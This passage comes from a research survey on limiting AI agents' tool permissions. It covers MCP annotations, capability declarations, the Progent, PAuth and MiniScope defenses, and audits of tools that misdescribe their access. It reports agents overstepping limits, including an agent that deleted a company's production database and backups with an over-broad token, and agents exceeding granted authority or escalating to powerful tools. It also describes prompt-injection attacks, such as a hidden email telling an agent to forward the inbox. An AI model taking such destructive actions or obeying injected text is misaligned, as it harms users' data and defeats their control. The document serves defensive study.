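These studies can't be combined into one rate because they define excess differently. Suppose an agent has a database account with full control and answers a vague question with three read-only calls when one would do. By Ma and colleagues' method, the server has excess access. By Yang and colleagues' method, the agent has done nothing wrong, because it used no tool more powerful than necessary. By Zhang, Wan and colleagues' method, the agent has a scope inflation of 3.

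An October 2026 study by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon University uses another definition of excess, based on what the user allowed, which may be more or less than the task needed. SmarterArticles reports that agents exceeded the authority their users had granted in 19.2% of runs.

None of the studies measures bundling itself. That would require counting the permissions that each tool in a working runtime receives only because another tool needs them. Ma and colleagues examined servers one at a time. The experiment with permission lists comes closer, but it varied which tools a model could call, not what the tools' code could access.

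The experiments on tool choice also used simulated tools, which let researchers control exactly what each task requires but leave out the consequences of a mistake. Collections of real incidents include those consequences but lack that control. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* gathers 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells data security products, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. The cases establish that such damage happens outside the laboratory, but a list of failures can't provide a failure rate without a count of the tasks that went well.

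### A deleted production database

On April 24, 2026, an agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The agent was the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

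Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of a system for testing changes, when it used a token for Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. The token had been made for managing custom web domains, but Railway also accepted it for deleting the storage volumes that held live customer data.

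The agent sent Railway one request, which deleted the database and the backups attached to its volume. Crane said this took nine seconds. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage.

When asked to explain, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. That is weak evidence of why it acted, since a model can produce a plausible explanation without any record of what caused its choice. Crane, who lost customers' data while using Cursor and Railway, also had a reason to blame them. But the mismatch between the token's purpose and its permissions is enough to explain how a mistake in a test environment could reach live data.

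The main cause was one over-broad token. If it had covered only domains, Railway would have refused the request, no matter how many tools shared the agent's runtime. An agent with a single tool could have done the same damage with the same token, so bundling was not necessary for the accident.

Shared access may still have contributed, because an agent working on a staging task could use a token meant for another job. Sandboxing each tool separately would have prevented the deletion only if the tool that contacted Railway had no access to that token. PocketOS would also have lost less if the token hadn't given access to its backups.

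## How can a tool call declare the access it needs?

When PocketOS's agent sent a request to delete the database, Railway could check whether the token was valid but not what task the request was for. A capability declaration supplies some of the missing information by stating what access a server, a tool or a single call needs. A runtime or service can then compare a request with the declaration before carrying out the request.

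### Servers, tools and calls

The broadest declarations cover a whole server, such as the manifest AgentBound gives each MCP server. An annotation covers a single tool, and a call-level declaration covers one request with its arguments, such as reading one folder of tests.

The union argument applies inside a tool as well as between tools. A declaration for tool t must cover every call that anyone might make to it. If those calls are c₁ to cₘ, and N(c) is the access that call c needs, the declaration must contain

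N(c₁) ∪ N(c₂) ∪ … ∪ N(cₘ).

A server's manifest must list every permission that any call to any of its tools might need. Declaring access for each call instead makes little difference for a calendar reader, because all its calls need the same permission. It can remove the most excess access for a test runner or a tool that runs commands, because one call may need very little access and the next may need almost everything.

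Most deployed declarations cover servers or tools rather than individual calls. An Android manifest covers a whole app, and MCP annotations are fixed labels on a tool's definition. MCP's authorization rules come closer to covering individual calls, because when a server refuses a call, the scopes it lists can depend on the call's arguments. But the runtime receives these scopes only after a refusal, and the token it then obtains also works for later calls.

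### Who writes the declaration

A tool's developer knows the code but not the user's task, so the developer has to write a declaration that suits everyone who installs the tool. The runtime can inspect the actual arguments of each call. The model has the most information about why it is making the call, but its context may also include text from an attacker. The runtime can avoid that problem by deriving a policy from the user's request before the agent processes anything else.

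*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a system for coding agents that combines several of these sources. CapScope turns a prediction of what the task will need into a permission ceiling for the whole task before any repository text or tool output is available. It then checks each call before the tool runs. It classifies tools by whether they read, write or execute, and recognizes commands that only read or navigate, such as `ls` and `grep`. When the main agent delegates work to a sub-agent, the model proposes the sub-agent's permissions in the same call, and these must fall within the ceiling.

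A ceiling is useful there because models don't reliably infer which permissions a job requires. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) reports an experiment in which leading models left out permissions that a task needed and also granted unused or sensitive ones. Telling a model to be more cautious would therefore not be enough, since it might grant fewer unnecessary permissions but leave out more of the necessary ones.

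### MCP's four hints

The Model Context Protocol added tool annotations in its March 26, 2025 revision. The protocol's blog post on annotations lists four true-or-false annotations in addition to a display title.

| Hint | What "true" means | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't modify its environment | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool's changes may destroy something, not just add to it | True |
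| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside entities, not a closed domain | True |

A runtime should assume that a tool without annotations makes destructive changes, is unsafe to repeat and interacts with the outside world. With this default, forgetting to annotate a read-only tool only causes an unnecessary confirmation prompt. If the runtime instead treated unannotated tools as harmless, a deletion tool that a developer forgot to annotate could run without any prompt.

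The protocol's designers made annotations optional so that developers could publish servers easily. Many servers omit them, and runtimes differ in how strictly they apply the cautious defaults. Runtimes that use the hints do so mostly to decide when to ask for confirmation. A runtime might skip the prompt for a read-only tool from a trusted server and show a warning before a destructive one. It could also retry a failed call if the tool is idempotent, and check the output of an open-world tool for untrusted content.

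When the post appeared, about a year after the hints did, no MCP client let users filter tools by annotation or showed annotations in approval prompts. The nearest equivalent was a read-only mode in GitHub's server, which about 17% of users had turned on.

Even if all four hints were true, they would describe a tool's access poorly. They describe its behavior without naming the data it uses, so a tool that reads source code and one that reads medical records could have identical hints. They also can't vary from call to call. A test runner must set `readOnlyHint` to false because some of its calls run programs, and that label also applies to calls that only list files. A group of companies that build MCP software is considering whether a runtime should evaluate some annotations during use instead of relying on fixed labels.

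### A rule for one call

A runtime can combine declarations from several sources by giving each call only the permissions on which they all agree:

access = what the call declares ∩ what the manifest allows ∩ what the user granted ∩ what the task permits.

Suppose a user asks the five-tool assistant which test files a project has. The model calls the test runner with an option that lists the files without running them.

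| Source | Permissions |
|---|---|
| The call declares | fs.read |
| The manifest allows the test runner | fs.read, fs.write, exec |
| The user granted the assistant | All six |
| The task permits | fs.read |
| Access for this call | fs.read |

Under the shared policy, the same call had all six permissions. If the model then tried to run the tests, the call would declare fs.read, fs.write and exec, but it would still be allowed only fs.read because the user had asked only for a list, so the runtime would have to refuse the call or ask the user. If the user had asked the model to run the tests, the call would get all three permissions.

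*Bounded Agents* (2026) formalizes such a rule for agents that delegate to other agents. Each scope lists the permitted resources, action types and data classes, along with forbidden combinations of actions. To combine two scopes, the system takes the intersection of each of the three permitted sets and the union of the forbidden combinations. The order of combination doesn't matter, and an agent further down the chain can't remove a restriction.

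Under this rule, an overly broad declaration from one source does limited damage. If the call had declared all six permissions, the task would still have limited it to fs.read. But the call fails if any source's declaration is too narrow. If each of the four sources independently omitted a necessary permission in 2% of calls, about 8% of calls would fail (1 − 0.98⁴).

The rule also leaves open how to treat a missing declaration. Treating it as a request for everything in the manifest keeps old tools working but doesn't narrow access for that call. Treating it as a request for nothing is safer but breaks every tool whose developer hasn't updated it. Something outside the tool also has to enforce the result, because calculating the permissions doesn't restrict the code.

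### Progent

*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) defines excessive agency as an agent keeping permissions it doesn't need, and insufficient agency as an agent failing to use a tool it needs. A system that narrows access has to avoid both, so its rate of completed tasks matters as much as its rate of blocked attacks.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks every tool call against rules about tool names and arguments. A rule might allow Slack messages only to a particular person. The system applies the rules that forbid calls first, then those that allow them, and blocks any call that matches neither. Ordinary code performs this check, but a language model writes the rules.

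1. From the request alone, the model writes a policy that allows only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of the user's recent mail, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes rules for reading mail, looking up the account and sending Slack messages. These would add permissions, so they need approval.
3. The lookup returns the user's Slack name. The model proposes to allow messages only to that name, and Progent applies the change automatically because it only removes permissions.
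4. One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. The agent tries to send the email, but no rule allows it, so Progent blocks the call.

The hidden instruction might also have misled the model that writes the rules. To guard against this, Progent compares each proposed policy P′ with the current policy P. If A(P) is the set of calls that P allows, Progent applies the change automatically only when

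A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

It checks this with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true. The solver looks for a call that the new policy would allow and the old one would not. If it finds one, the change needs approval, so the set of allowed calls can only shrink between approvals.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on two benchmarks of simulated tasks that contain prompt injections. The share of successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, which covers banking, travel, Slack and office work, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB. On both benchmarks, the agents completed about as many tasks as they did without Progent.

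These results came from a setting that approved every expansion automatically, to represent a careless user. When the initial policy was never updated, 2.5% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded. None succeeded with human review, but the researchers assumed a reviewer who understood security and would, for instance, refuse to allow payments to just anyone. Results for ordinary users could fall anywhere between those for the careless user and those for the expert reviewer.

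On AgentDojo, the researchers also allowed non-sensitive read-only tools for every task, so the test measures control over an agent's actions more than limits on what it reads. They excluded two attacks that led the agent to book a different hotel, because permission rules cannot stop an agent from choosing badly among permitted options. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of tools the task needed.

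*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that a malicious tool result could cause an update that loosens those policies. The solver detects any loosening but can't determine whether it is legitimate, so the objection still applies when the approver accepts updates too readily. Shi and colleagues tested three attacks on the updates, again with automatic approval, and found only a marginal increase in successful attacks.

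There are also fewer attacks for Progent to prevent when the model itself resists injection better. With Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in 2025, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 6.8% to 0.5%.

### MiniScope and the smallest set of permissions

Progent's rules come from a model's judgment. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) object in *MiniScope* to relying on a model to confine an agent, and to policies that only a security expert can write. Their system works with the permissions of users' online accounts. It derives a hierarchy from the OAuth scopes, in which broad scopes contain narrower ones. It then computes the minimal set of permissions the agent's plan needs and asks the user to approve it.

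*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that there may be more than one minimal set of permissions. For example, an agent could find a meeting time by reading the user's calendar or by searching the user's mail. Neither permission contains the other, so neither is strictly smaller. MiniScope chooses between such options with an integer program, a method for finding the combination of yes-or-no choices with the lowest total weight. The result depends on the weight somebody has assigned to each permission, because least privilege alone can't determine whether a calendar is more private than a mailbox.

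### PAuth

An OAuth scope can permit bank transfers, but it can't restrict that permission to one transfer of a particular amount to a particular person. In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that narrower scopes can't fix this, because the right amount may depend on something the agent learns during the task. Their system, PAuth, has each service work out from the user's request which calls it should receive. In their example, the user asks the agent to pay a quarter of their Citi credit card balance from their Chase account if the balance is over $1,000.

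1. The user signs the request, and the runtime sends it to both banks. A language model at each bank translates it into a short program. Ordinary code then extracts the call that the bank should expect. For Chase, this is a transfer to the Citi card of the balance divided by four, on condition that the balance exceeds $1,000.
2. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in a signed record, called an envelope, which also states how Citi produced the number.
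3. The agent asks Chase to transfer $300 and attaches the envelope. Chase verifies Citi's signature, checks the condition, calculates the amount itself and accepts the call.
4. If the agent asks for $301, or names another recipient, the call doesn't match and Chase asks the user.

The agent doesn't help decide what Chase should expect, so an attacker who takes over the agent can't widen its access. The banks' models are also hard to mislead, because they translate the user's signed request without reading web pages or emails.

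Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks and 634 calls that deviated from them, for example by changing the recipient of a payment or skipping a condition. PAuth stopped all 634 and referred them to the user. An OAuth scope would have allowed every call that changed only the arguments. After the researchers rewrote the vague tasks to include all the details, PAuth let all 100 tasks run without prompting the user.

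With the tasks in their original wording, 71 of the 100 ran without a prompt. The other 29 left something out or referred to a file for the details. One asked the agent to add a new colleague to the "necessary" Slack channels without naming them. This lower figure is the better guide to everyday use. It may still be too high, because the researchers acknowledge that the benchmark's tasks are mostly unambiguous and self-contained.

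PAuth also requires every service involved to see the full text of the user's request, have a language model that translates it correctly, and install the checking software. A company can instead run a trusted proxy that performs the checks for a service, but the proxy then holds the broad OAuth tokens.

### Causal gating

The system by Iyer and Suresh Babu, whose scale of tool dangers appeared earlier, narrows the list of tools that the model sees at each step. Each tool has a contract that states what must be true before it runs, what it makes true, how risky it is and, for risky tools, what authorization it requires. Sending an email, for instance, requires a confirmed recipient. The system looks for the chain of tools with the lowest score that leads from the current state to the user's goal, where

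score = number of steps + λ × total risk.

It then shows the model only the next tools in that chain and hides any risky tool whose authorization is missing. If no tools remain, it offers one that can establish the authorization, such as a tool that confirms the recipient. If no such tool exists, it stops and asks for help.

The number λ sets how heavily the system weighs a tool's risk against extra steps. A high-risk tool has a risk of 4, so the system chooses a safe chain that is five steps longer only if λ is at least 5 ÷ 4 = 1.25. With λ at 0.5, it kept choosing risky shortcuts and then refusing to authorize them, and half of the tasks that needed an authorized action failed. With λ at 2, it completed all 182 tasks.

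Iyer and Suresh Babu also tested injected instructions on seven language models. 25% of the attempts led to a dangerous call when the system ignored risk and authorization, and none did when it considered both. The 25% was the same for every model because 20 of the 80 test tasks contained a dangerous shortcut, so it reflects the test's design, not how often real agents fail.

The protection disappeared when the researchers let injected text set the authorization facts, and 25% of the attacks succeeded again. Even without forgery, the protection depends on who defines those facts. In the benchmark, reading an email is enough to make its deletion "approved", a definition few users would accept.

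### Showing agents the privilege of their tools

The systems above use declarations to restrict an agent. A declaration might also help an agent restrain itself, if the model can see how much power each tool has. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues tested this in October 2026 in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* They found no earlier evaluation of whether agents use hints such as MCP's.

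The experiment reused the scenarios of Yang, Bu and colleagues, in which three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones can all do the job. Each ordinary tool failed on the first call and worked on the second, so an agent that retried never needed a powerful one.

The researchers labeled each tool's description with a class (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. In a task to change an employee's manager, the normal personnel tool was labeled "write, cost 3/10", and a tool that edited the database directly, bypassing the usual checks, was labeled "administer, cost 8/10". The agent could choose either tool.

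Eight models ran every scenario under five conditions: no extra information, the labels, an instruction to prefer the least powerful tool and retry before escalating, the labels and instruction together, and control labels that gave only a typical response time. The table shows how often each model used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones ("early use") and how often it completed the task without any powerful tool ("safe completion").

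| Model | Early use: no information | Labels | Labels and instruction | Safe completion: no information | Labels | Labels and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 63.4% | 48.0% | 6.8% | 11.8% | 14.0% | 31.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6% | 40.6% | 16.2% | 6.4% | 5.0% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 19.1% | 2.9% | 18.8% | 21.5% | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 5.7% | 0.9% | 3.9% | 5.7% | 30.7% |
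| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 5.5% | 1.7% | 5.5% | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9% | 3.9% | 2.0% | 69.1% | 41.4% | 51.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 50.9% | 52.4% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.1% | 0.9% | 11.9% | 14.7% | 20.0% |

The labels reduced early use in every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had almost none to begin with. The response times produced no statistically significant reduction in any model, and they raised DeepSeek's rate from 18.6% to 30.7%. The improvement therefore came from the privilege information, not just from the added text in the description.

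But in many cases the labels only delayed the use of a powerful tool. Qwen3.5-397B's early use of powerful tools fell by 19.3 percentage points, but its use of them after trying all the ordinary tools rose by 15.1 points. In one scenario about publishing an article, without labels it tried one ordinary tool before switching to a powerful one, and with labels it tried all three ordinary tools once before switching. When it was given the instruction as well as the labels, it retried the first tool, which worked.

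The combination gave the most safe completions for five models. For GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the instruction alone did better, with 68.9% and 30.0%. Claude's totals are low partly because of how the test was scored. Claude usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. The test counted this as a failure, although many users would prefer it to escalation. Llama's early use fell partly because it finished fewer tasks. After an error it often called a tool that didn't exist, about three times as often with the labels as without them.

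In the main experiment, the cost labels separated ordinary tools from powerful ones perfectly in every scenario. Real labels would be less accurate. In a smaller test with 100 scenarios and two Qwen models, the researchers replaced 30% of the costs with random numbers, and most of the benefit remained, so labels can still help when some are wrong by accident. But Parkinson and colleagues note that a model can follow a wrong label, so the labels must come from a source that an attacker can't change.

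### Wrong refusals, delay and vague tasks

Every system that narrows access will sometimes block legitimate work. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) lists this as a drawback of sandboxes, detailed policies and narrow tokens, and notes that a policy mistake can create a vulnerability as well as break a feature. The refusals in these tests were mild because PAuth's 29 vague tasks could continue once the user answered a prompt, but an agent working overnight would have to wait until morning for that answer.

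The added delay and expense depend on when a system calls a language model. PAuth calls one once per task at each service, for between $0.002 and $0.038, and its later checks are ordinary code. Progent calls a model after each tool call to check whether the policy might need an update and, if so, calls it again to write the new rules, which adds more delay and expense in long tasks. Iyer and Suresh Babu's gating used about 17% more text per task than the version without risk and authorization, mainly because of the extra authorization steps. They estimate that showing the model all 100 or so tools at every step would take about 22 times as much text as gating does.

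Vague tasks are harder to handle because a policy derived from a task can't be more precise than the task itself. PAuth suggests that the agent first look up the missing details, add them to the request and highlight them for the user to confirm. The user then approves one specific request instead of a series of calls, which matters because 44 of the paper's 100 tasks needed at least three calls and 26 needed at least five. However, the agent may have found those details in an attacker's email, so the protection depends on how carefully the user reads the highlighted text.

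### Approval fatigue

Most of these designs send the difficult cases to the user, and users tend to say yes. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Sharma and colleagues expect people who face a stream of technical requests to do the same, and add that many will turn on automatic approval.

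The 93% approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. If one prompt in a thousand were harmful, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99.9% of them. Measuring fatigue requires knowing how often users approve requests they should refuse, which the approval rate doesn't show. It does show that most prompts interrupt users with requests they then approve, which gives them little reason to read the next one closely.

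Progent reduces the number of prompts by asking the user only about policy updates that expand access, which made up 6% of its updates on AgentDojo. These prompts may be harder to answer, though, because the user has to judge a proposed set of rules rather than one concrete action.

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa use an example to show why narrow grants produce so many permission requests. A common type of GitHub token lets an agent use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can access. Summarizing the open issues of one repository takes two read-only tools. A token limited to those two would be much safer, but if the user next asks the agent to fix a failing build, it has to ask again, this time for permission to write code.

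In one proposal, the agent's owner sets an outer limit once, and the agent borrows permissions within it. Each loan expires after a while and draws on a budget that refills over time. Stronger permissions use more of the budget, with suggested weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The model can see these weights and return permissions early to save its budget. If the budget runs out, the owner gets a single combined request.

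Nobody has tested the full proposal. The budget and expiry dates would limit the agent's access even if the model ignored the prices. The proposal also aims to get models to choose lower-priced permissions by showing them the prices. The label experiment only partly supports this, since seeing the prices often changed the order in which models tried their tools but not whether they eventually used a powerful one.

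## How often do tools misstate what they access?

A system that narrows an agent's access relies on information about what each tool does, much of which comes from the tool's developer. MCP has no built-in way to check a developer's description against the code. Parkinson and colleagues found that privilege labels still helped when some were wrong at random, but developers' mistakes may not be random.

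### Direction and cause

A tool under-declares if its code can use access that the tool doesn't declare, and over-declares if it declares access that its code can't use. The same tool can do both. For example, a calendar tool might declare that it reads the calendar and the contact list, while its code reads the calendar and sends data over the network. It under-declares its network access and over-declares its access to contacts.

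Misstatements have several causes.

| Cause | Example | Usual direction |
|---|---|---|
| Stale text | A developer adds an upload feature and doesn't update the description | Under, or over if the developer removed a feature |
| Vague wording | "Process local files" could mean reading, renaming or deleting them | Unclear |
| Convenience | A developer lists every permission so that nothing fails | Over |
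| Deceit | A developer marks a tool that deletes files as read-only | Under |
| Change after approval | A server's operator replaces the code that the user approved | Under |

Researchers mostly measure the mismatch between a tool's description and its behavior without attributing intent, because the cause is usually hard to establish from outside. A description that omits an upload looks the same whether the developer forgot to mention it or hid it.

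Researchers can measure changes made after approval by comparing versions of a tool. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) reports that developers later modified 32.5% of the tools in its sample and withdrew another 22.1%. Most of these changes were probably ordinary maintenance, and many would not have affected access. But Shen and colleagues report that MCP clients don't alert users when a tool's definition changes, so a user wouldn't notice a change that did affect access. An operator can also replace a tool's code without changing its definition.

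A tool can even change without its developer doing anything, if it downloads the latest version of a third-party package. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found 2,871 agent skills that declared third-party packages, and 2,830 of them had at least one package with no fixed version.

*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), which tracked an MCP registry for 89 days, recommends tying each approval to the exact content approved and periodically checking every server. It warns that rechecking only the servers that have changed most in the past misses too many outdated descriptions.

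### What developers gain from a wrong declaration

A tool that understates its access can avoid approval prompts, because some runtimes ask less often when a tool looks harmless. The code editor Visual Studio Code skips the prompt for tools marked read-only. The coding agent Codex CLI skips it for tools marked non-destructive and either read-only or limited to a closed domain.

In most runtimes, a false label doesn't yet help a tool avoid approval. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced the default behavior of 41 open-source runtimes, 25 finished applications and 16 kits for building agents. Thirty-two had no approval step to avoid. In 39 of the 41, marking a tool as destructive changed nothing.

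The reward for mislabeling a tool would grow if more runtimes relied on annotations. Yao and colleagues paired each destructive tool in their sample with each of the 25 applications and found that the application did not enforce approval in 60.7% of the pairs. If every application asked for approval unless a tool's annotations marked it as read-only or non-destructive, that share would fall to 5.4%. The remaining pairs involve destructive tools that their developers marked as safe. Across all 41 runtimes, the figure rises to at least 10.6% when it includes destructive tools that the researchers' automatic search missed.

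Some of those "safe" labels may be correct, since human reviewers judged a few of the supposedly destructive actions to be reversible. But developers wrote the labels when labels made little difference. The stricter policy would also prompt users in 82.6% of the pairs whose tools the search wrongly flagged as destructive, up from 32.5%. Developers would then have a strong reason to mark their tools as safe, and some would do so wrongly.

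Over-declaring permissions mainly avoids failures, since a missing permission causes an error but an unneeded one doesn't. A developer can over-declare an MCP tool by leaving out its annotations, because the protocol treats unannotated tools as destructive by default.

Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, found no annotations on 58.8% of 2,766 tools. On each of the 194 servers in the sample, either all the tools had annotations or none did, which suggests that developers decide whether to annotate for a whole server at once.

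Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, found that 74.0% of 98,291 tools from remote servers had at least one annotation. But a single publisher supplied 45% of the tools and annotated all of them. Among the other publishers' tools, 52.8% had at least one annotation.

Only 3.1% of the tools in this census explicitly declared a destructive operation, but the true share is probably much higher. In 40 code repositories that Yao and colleagues examined in full, 319 of 1,519 tools (21%) were destructive. The samples differ, but missing annotations probably account for much of the gap. A cautiously designed runtime would treat a missing annotation as a warning.

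### Comparing descriptions with code

Annotations are only four true-or-false values, while a model chooses tools mainly by their names, arguments and written descriptions. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, measured how often these match the code. They compare a tool's functionality, meaning the task it performs, and its effects on the system around it. A tool is inconsistent if

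claimed functionality ≠ actual functionality, or actual effects ⊈ claimed effects.

Under the second condition, a tool is inconsistent if it has an effect it doesn't disclose. The definition doesn't count a tool as inconsistent for disclosing an effect it never has.

The researchers distinguish seven types of inconsistency. Most of their examples involve a tool described as searching local files by name.

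| Type | What is wrong | Does it misstate access? |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared functionality | The tool also searches cloud storage | Yes, it under-declares |
| Overclaimed functionality | The description promises a cloud search that the code lacks | It may over-declare |
| Misclaimed functionality | The tool deletes the file instead | Yes |
| Ambiguous functionality | The description says only "process local files" | Unclear |
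| Undeclared resource use | The tool first indexes the whole disk | Sometimes |
| Undeclared change | The tool loosens the permissions on the folder | Yes, it under-declares |
| Undeclared data leak | The tool uploads the search text to an outside server | Yes, it under-declares |

Their program, DCIChecker, works in four steps.

1. It finds each tool in a server's source code and extracts the description that the model would see.
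2. It collects the tool's main function and the project's own functions that it calls, up to three levels deep. It also lists sensitive operations, such as network requests and reading stored keys.
3. It gives a language model two opposed prompts. One asks whether the description and code are consistent, and the other asks whether they are inconsistent. Each answer includes a reason and, if there is a mismatch, its type.
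4. If the answers agree, including on the type, DCIChecker accepts them. If they don't, a third prompt asks the model to weigh both sets of reasons and decide.

DCIChecker uses opposed prompts because language models tend to go along with how a question is framed. On 400 real tools that the researchers checked by hand, the first prompt alone found only 47% of the inconsistencies. The second found all of them, but 21% of its reports were false alarms. With arbitration, which 38% of the tools needed, DCIChecker found 97.46% of the inconsistencies (recall), and 96.00% of its reports were correct (precision).

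That recall is probably too high for tools in general. DCIChecker had flagged half of the 400 tools, but only about one in nine of all those it checked. Of the 200 it had passed, five were inconsistent. If the same 2.5% applies to all 15,123 tools it passed, it missed about 380 and its recall is nearer 83%. This estimate is rough because it rests on five errors.

The full measurement covered 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python. DCIChecker found 1,907 inconsistent tools, or 9.93%. Excluding the 2,170 tools that had no description to check raises the rate to 11.20%. Correcting for the estimated false positives and false negatives would raise it to about 13%. Of the servers, 35% had at least one inconsistent tool, but 8% accounted for 60% of the cases.

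Only some of these cases misstate access. Undeclared side effects made up 24.8% and mismatched functionality the other 75.2%. Overclaimed functionality was the largest single type, at 35.40%. A tool whose description lists a feature it lacks may waste the agent's time, but it usually doesn't access anything the user wouldn't expect.

About 2.5% of all tools under-declare their access if we count only the cases with undeclared side effects, and about 6.4% do if we count every case except the overclaimed ones. This range is approximate because the researchers counted each case under its main type, and some cases have two. For example, one tool promised to convert PDF files locally but uploaded them to an outside service, so it both overclaimed a feature and leaked data.

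Some of the other examples would matter to anyone deciding whether to approve a call. A tool for saving generated code also changed the file's permissions. A tool described as only repeating a message added a secret key to its reply. A tool for placing orders on a financial exchange was described as asking the user for confirmation, but its code submitted the order directly. Overstating a safeguard in this way can be as harmful as understating access.

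### Skills that leave out what their code does

An agent skill's instructions also serve as its description. *Do Skill Descriptions Tell the Truth?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the instructions with the code in 4,556 skills from Anthropic, OpenAI and two community directories. Two reviewers independently read every skill. The study also tested an automatic checker, SkillScope, against the reviewers' judgments, and 84.8% of its reports were correct.

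The reviewers separated descriptions that omit something important from those that are just less detailed than the code. For example, if a description says that a skill reads local files and produces a report, but not which folder the code saves the report in, it is just less detailed. But if the description mentions only reading and analyzing files, and the code also reads an access key and sends it to an outside address, the skill is inconsistent.

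By this standard, 428 skills (9.4%) were inconsistent and 1,106 (24.3%) were merely less detailed. An automatic check that treated every missing detail as a fault would reject about a third of all skills.

SkillScope found 413 of the 428 inconsistent skills, and the researchers sorted those 413 by what the description left out. In 212, the code used a credential and sent it to an outside service. In 91, the code put text from the user or local files into commands that the computer then ran. Another 54 contained undisclosed code that ran local programs, changed permissions or installed software. These three groups account for 86% of the 413.

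The largest group is often less serious than it sounds. Most online services require a key with each request, and the researchers counted a skill in this group even if its description named the service but not the key. Such a skill may be sending the key to the correct service. The omission still matters to a user deciding whether to let the skill use a key that can also delete data.

The rate is close to DCIChecker's 9.93%, but He, Li and colleagues counted only undisclosed behavior relevant to security, while more than a third of DCIChecker's cases were overclaimed features. Undisclosed access therefore appears to be more common in these skills than in the MCP tools. Seo and colleagues found a similar problem in Android libraries, most of which could use permissions missing from their documentation.

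Even a skill whose description matches its code can lead to unexpected actions, because the agent also writes its own commands, which a check of the skill's files can't find. In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) recorded 144 commands that an agent ran while following the instructions of 39 skills. Only two appeared word for word in the instructions, and 34.7% had a type of consequence that none of the example code showed. Taneja and Weber work for a company and tested only one agent, so the percentage may not hold for other agents.

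### A permission field that restricts nothing

Skills also have an `allowed-tools` field, which names tools that the agent may use without asking the user. It looks like an Android permission list, but in at least one major agent, the skill can still use every other tool, subject to the usual prompts.

Pandey and colleagues compared this field with the contents of skills from two marketplaces, ClawHub and skillsmp. They checked five kinds of access, including running commands, reading files and using the network. Of 6,061 skills with readable settings, 770 (12.7%) used the field.

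| Result | Skills | Share of the 770 |
|---|---|---|
| Under-declared only | 300 | 39% |
| Over-declared only | 147 | 19% |
| Both | 157 | 20% |
| Matched | 166 | 22% |

Overall, 59% under-declared something and 39% over-declared something. Developers tended to leave out command execution and network access, and to list file reading unnecessarily. On ClawHub, 88% of the declaring skills under-declared, compared with 31% on skillsmp.

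Android developers more often made the opposite mistake of requesting permissions their apps didn't need. Pandey and colleagues attribute the difference to enforcement. An Android app can't use a permission it hasn't requested, so developers learn to request enough, but a skill still works if its developer doesn't list a tool it uses.

Over-declaration gives a skill more freedom because listing an unneeded tool removes the permission prompt for it. Under-declaration keeps the prompt in place, but it may mislead someone who reads the list as a full account of what the skill can do.

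The 59% can include honest omissions, because the field's specification describes a list of tools to approve in advance, not a complete inventory. A careful developer might leave out the tool for running commands so that the user has to approve each command. Developers also can't use the field to declare credential use, which was the most common omission He, Li and colleagues found.

The measurements also have weaknesses. Language models inferred what each skill could do, and the scanner belongs to Metano Labs, where several of the researchers work. Nobody outside the company has evaluated it. Test runs offer some support for the measurements. Of 91 skills with access declarations that used at least one of the five kinds of access, 54 used a kind they had not declared.

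### File tools that reach too far

A description can also be accurate about what a tool does but misleading about what it can access. Huang, Tang and colleagues looked for MCP tools that could open files beyond those their descriptions and settings justified if an outsider influenced the arguments passed to them.

A first screen compared what 4,806 servers were for with what they could do. Of these, 787 (16.4%) could work with files although their classification didn't include file management. Those servers merit a closer look, but the 16.4% is not a rate of misstatement. A server that stores an agent's notes, for instance, has good reason to write to the disk.

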